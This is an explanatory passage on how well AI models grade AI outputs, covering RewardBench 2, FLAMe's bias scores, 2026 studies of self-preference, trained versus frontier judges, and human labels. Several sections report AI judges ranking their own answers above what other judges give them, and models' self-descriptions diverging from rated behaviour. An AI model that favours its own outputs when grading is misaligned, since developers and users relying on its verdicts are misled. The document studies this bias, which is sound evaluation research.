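*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the old prompts with unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. It added tests of factual accuracy, of following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and of handling questions with several equally good answers. In most categories the judge now has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

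Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. ArmoRM, for example, fell from 90.4 to 66.5. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a judge that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time, if its three comparisons were independent. The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1, for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Since Google has not announced a release of FLAMe's weights, outsiders can't test how much of its lead it would keep on the new questions.

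Malik and colleagues also found signs that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

A high RewardBench score is also a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found something similar when they used 17 reward models to train copies of one chatbot, which scored 54.1 on a set of standard tests beforehand. Five reward models with RewardBench scores of 87 to 89 produced chatbots that scored 54.5 to 58.5, while nine others with RewardBench scores of 76 to 86 produced chatbots that scored 59.5 to 60.7. Mismatches between the reward models and the chatbot's training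 mattered more than accuracy on the benchmark. Three of the first five were built on a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than the chatbot was, and the other two had learned from different prompts than those used to train the chatbot.

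## Was FLAMe less biased, and can AI models be trusted to grade AI outputs?

FLAMe scored as much less biased than GPT-4 on CoBBLEr, the benchmark Vu and colleagues used to test for six biases in AI judges. Lower scores are better. FLAMe and FLAMe-RM averaged 0.13 and FLAMe-Opt-RM 0.15, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for Llama-2-70B. But a judge that chose at random would average 0.30, slightly better than GPT-4, so the average means little without the six individual scores.

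In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 16 language models' answers to 50 questions and had each model compare the answers in pairs. They showed every pair twice, in opposite orders, usually with neutral labels such as "System Star" and "System Square".

| Bias | Example | Random | Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
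| Order | The judge picks whichever answer comes first, even after the two swap places | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Compassion fade | The judge behaves differently when the labels are real names, such as "Alpaca" and "Vicuna" | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Length | The judge tends to pick the longer answer | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Egocentric | GPT-4 picks the answer that GPT-4 wrote | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
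| Bandwagon | The judge picks System Star after reading that 85% of people prefer it | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Attentional | The judge picks System Star after reading that it likes oranges and apples | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama-2-70B's low scores are doubtful. Koo and colleagues call its results abnormal and suggest this is because it often failed to give a valid verdict.

### Where the lead over GPT-4 came from

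FLAMe scored worse than GPT-4 on bandwagon bias (0.18 against 0.00), contrary to Vu and colleagues' claim that it matches or outperforms GPT-4 on all six biases. But FLAMe may not have been the worse judge, because Koo and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to pick the supposedly popular answer about 25% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never did. GPT-4 may have reacted against the fake popularity statistic instead of ignoring it.

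FLAMe and GPT-4 have the same total, 0.29, for order, length, bandwagon and attentional bias. The difference between their averages comes entirely from compassion fade and egocentric bias, the two hardest scores to interpret.

The compassion score is a second measure of order bias, taken while the judge can see the models' names. Showing the names raised GPT-4's score from 0.23 to 0.79 but FLAMe's only from 0.08 to 0.09, which counts in FLAMe's favour. However, the score can't rule out favouritism towards a particular name. A judge that always chose the answer labelled "GPT-4" would score a perfect 0, because the order of the answers wouldn't affect its choice.

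The egocentric score measures how often a judge prefers its own answer, regardless of quality. Koo and colleagues warn that a model such as GPT-4 may choose its own answers because they are better. GPT-4's score fell from 0.78 to 0.06 when they showed the models' real names. Vu and colleagues used only the first figure. With the second, GPT-4's average would be 0.19. The second figure is also flawed, because GPT-4 mostly chose answers by position in that test.

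FLAMe's self-preference score of 0.38 is odd. Vu and colleagues argue that FLAMe avoids this bias because it isn't asked to grade its own responses. Neither FLAMe nor PaLM-2 is among the 16 models in CoBBLEr, and Vu and colleagues don't explain in the main text of their paper whose answers they counted as FLAMe's.

Even at face value, FLAMe's score of 0.38 is not evidence of self-preference, although it is above the random score of 0.25. The random score implies that a judge's choice of its own answer counts only if the judge makes it in both orders, which would happen a quarter of the time if it chose at random. A judge that ignored order and had no self-preference would choose its own answer in both orders about half the time, if its answers were of average quality. FLAMe changed its verdict with the order in only 8% of pairs, so under the same assumptions about self-preference and quality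 it would have scored about 0.46.

The comparison was also uneven. Vu and colleagues rewrote CoBBLEr in FLAMe's format but took GPT-4's figures from the 2023 study, which used different prompts. They did not run it on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4-0125, the main rivals in their accuracy tests. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that order, length and irrelevant remarks had little effect on FLAMe's choices.

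The result is still useful because people do worse. When Koo and colleagues gave similar tests to crowdworkers, 20% of their choices showed order bias, 47% followed the fake majority and 35% followed the irrelevant remark. FLAMe learned from human judgments without picking up these biases to the same degree. Vu and colleagues warn that it may have learned other human biases, such as those about race or gender, which CoBBLEr does not measure. *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* (2024) also reports less bias on CoBBLEr after training a judge, though the same scoring problems apply.

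### Is self-preference a bias?

When an AI judge ranks its own answer first, it may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Three studies from 2026 try to separate these explanations, but their findings conflict.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered all of them, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers scored each answer as follows:

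self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the score is +2. Because the score compares ranks of the same answer, a model doesn't score higher just for writing well.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Qwen ranked its own answer above a rival's only 18.8% of the time, but it still favoured itself because the other judges ranked its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer 99.4% of the time, but its gap was only 0.97 places because the other judges usually ranked its answers near the top too.

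On a subset of 200 questions, hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them showing. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to a familiar style or kind of evidence.

The study doesn't establish who was right about the answers, because the doctors' review was incomplete. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and will also rank other answers higher if they recommend it, which is consistency more than favouritism. This still distorts a ranking of models, because the winner depends partly on which model judges.

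*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the other judges also rated some of those selections highly, especially Kimi K2.6's.

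After the researchers adjusted for differences in how strict the judges were and how good the selectors were, models scored their own selections an average of 0.18 points higher. When the researchers also left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the difference was 0.003 points. The models' tastes were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. So a shared taste was not enough to produce self-preference on this task.

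Labels did produce self-preference. The same selections averaged about 4.9 when the prompt labeled them "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. Showing names slightly reduced self-preference in the medical study, but that may not conflict with this result, because a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't explicitly identify the answer as the judge's own.

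*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often each model chose its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

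Eight models favoured their own outputs, nine favoured other models' outputs and three were close to neutral. The scores ran from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the three neutral models, Llama-3.2-3B, was neutral only because it nearly always chose by position. The method relies on two AI judges to decide what counts as equal quality. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the judges 79.8% of the time.

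On this evidence, self-preference is real in some judges and absent or reversed in others. Counting how often a model picks its own output can easily overstate it. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose separately on accuracy, depth and three other qualities, then took a majority vote, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the more biased models. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different developers.

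A dedicated judge such as FLAMe avoids the most direct form of the problem, favouring its own answers, because it doesn't grade any. It could still favour text from PaLM-2, the model it was built from, and CoBBLEr can't test this because it contains no PaLM-2 answers. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own developer's models by 1.27 places, although that figure includes answers the judges wrote themselves. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a statistical model that estimates and corrects for such favouritism when researchers can't avoid using judges related to the models being graded.

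### Trained judges or frontier models?

FLAMe's results suggested that a fairly small model could learn to grade almost anything. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four other trained judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the first Prometheus) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The judges did well on tests that resembled their training. On Prometheus's own test, its ratings correlated at 0.864 with the reference scores, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4.

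They did badly elsewhere. The best of the four was right 55.2% of the time on conversations with several turns, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer looks more polished, the trained judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to look for a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, made almost no difference to their results. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into narrow classifiers that no longer followed instructions properly.

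They did not test FLAMe, which fits this description less well because it had learned several grading formats, while the four judges had each learned one or two. On the 11 held-out benchmarks in Vu and colleagues' paper, FLAMe beat the original PaLM-2-24B on nine, tied on one and lost on one by 0.6 points. Some of those gains are small enough to be due to chance, but a narrow classifier should have lost more often. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, which also include polished wrong answers, FLAMe scored well above guessing but below GPT-4-0125.

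Salesforce's 2025 FARE judges are a later test of FLAMe's idea. Xu and colleagues trained them on critiques the model wrote itself rather than on recorded explanations. For each example, the model wrote four critiques, each ending in a verdict. The team kept one that reached the correct verdict, trained the model on it and repeated the process with the next batch. If all four verdicts were wrong, they discarded the example.

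| Judge | JudgeBench (hard reasoning) | When2Call (tool use) | ProcessBench (errors in mathematical steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, before FARE training | 59.4 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 80.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

On JudgeBench and When2Call, a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so guessing scores 25%. FARE-20B scored highest on JudgeBench among the specialised open judges compared, ahead of some with 70 billion parameters. But GPT-5 beat it by more than 20 points, and gpt-oss-120B, an open general-purpose model without special training as a judge, beat it by 6. On When2Call, which tests tool use, both FARE models beat GPT-5.

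The likely reason is that the two tests require different skills. To find the error in a difficult proof, a judge has to be able to follow the proof, and practice at grading improves that ability only to a limited extent. Judging whether a model has called a tool correctly mostly requires knowing the rules, and FARE had trained on many examples of faulty calls. Training raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points on tool use and 5 on JudgeBench.

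Trained judges also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges (three models, each with three methods) on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics problems. All nine did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The smallest gains suggest that strong models' answers are sometimes harder to judge, even for a judge trained on similar ones.

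New questions reduced accuracy more. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge did worse on the unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points. The study did not include FLAMe, and it used mathematics, which is a demanding subject for a judge. But all of FLAMe's training data dates from before mid-2024, so it is probably also less accurate on newer questions. Xu and colleagues chose mostly datasets from 2024 or later for this reason.

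Developers can combine different kinds of judge. Huang and colleagues used a trained judge for the cases where its confidence was high and sent the rest to GPT-4. This combination matched GPT-4's accuracy for half the fees.

### Do judges need human labels?

Vu and colleagues built FLAMe on the premise that a judge should learn from people's judgments, not other models' verdicts. Self-Taught Evaluator, a method Wang and others published a month after FLAMe's preprint, needs neither. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a fixed model writes good and bad answers to a fairly small set of questions, fewer than 25,000. The method produces each pair with a known winner, so nobody has to state a preference. The judge compares the answers, and the developers train it on the reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

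The 70-billion-parameter version of a follow-up, EvalPlanner, scored 56.6 on JudgeBench, slightly above FARE-8B and well below FARE-20B. Xu and colleagues object that this approach produces only pairwise examples, and that a judge sees too few styles of writing if one model supplies all the answers. They cite an earlier comparison in which simpler training on more data generalised better. That comparison was Salesforce's own, so it isn't independent, but the objection about pairs is sound because pairwise data can't teach a judge to find the faulty step in a single solution.

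Labels also have to be correct, whether they come from people or models. Xu and colleagues cite "No Free Labels", a 2025 paper by Krumdick and others, for the finding that a judge can become much less accurate when it grades against a wrong reference answer, and they avoided having FARE write its own references. A model that can't solve a problem will probably write a wrong reference and then mark correct answers as mistakes. Human-checked references matter most on the hardest questions, where they are also the most expensive to obtain.

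The case for human labels is stronger for checking a judge. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three AI judges rate samples of the models' writing. The models' descriptions of their own "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it holds, a developer who checked a model's claims about itself only against other models' ratings would find more support for those claims than people's ratings provide.

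The people and the AI judges broadly agreed about the 25 models, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five traits. But they seem to have understood some traits differently. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more AI judges would not have revealed this difference, because judges that share a habit agree with one another.
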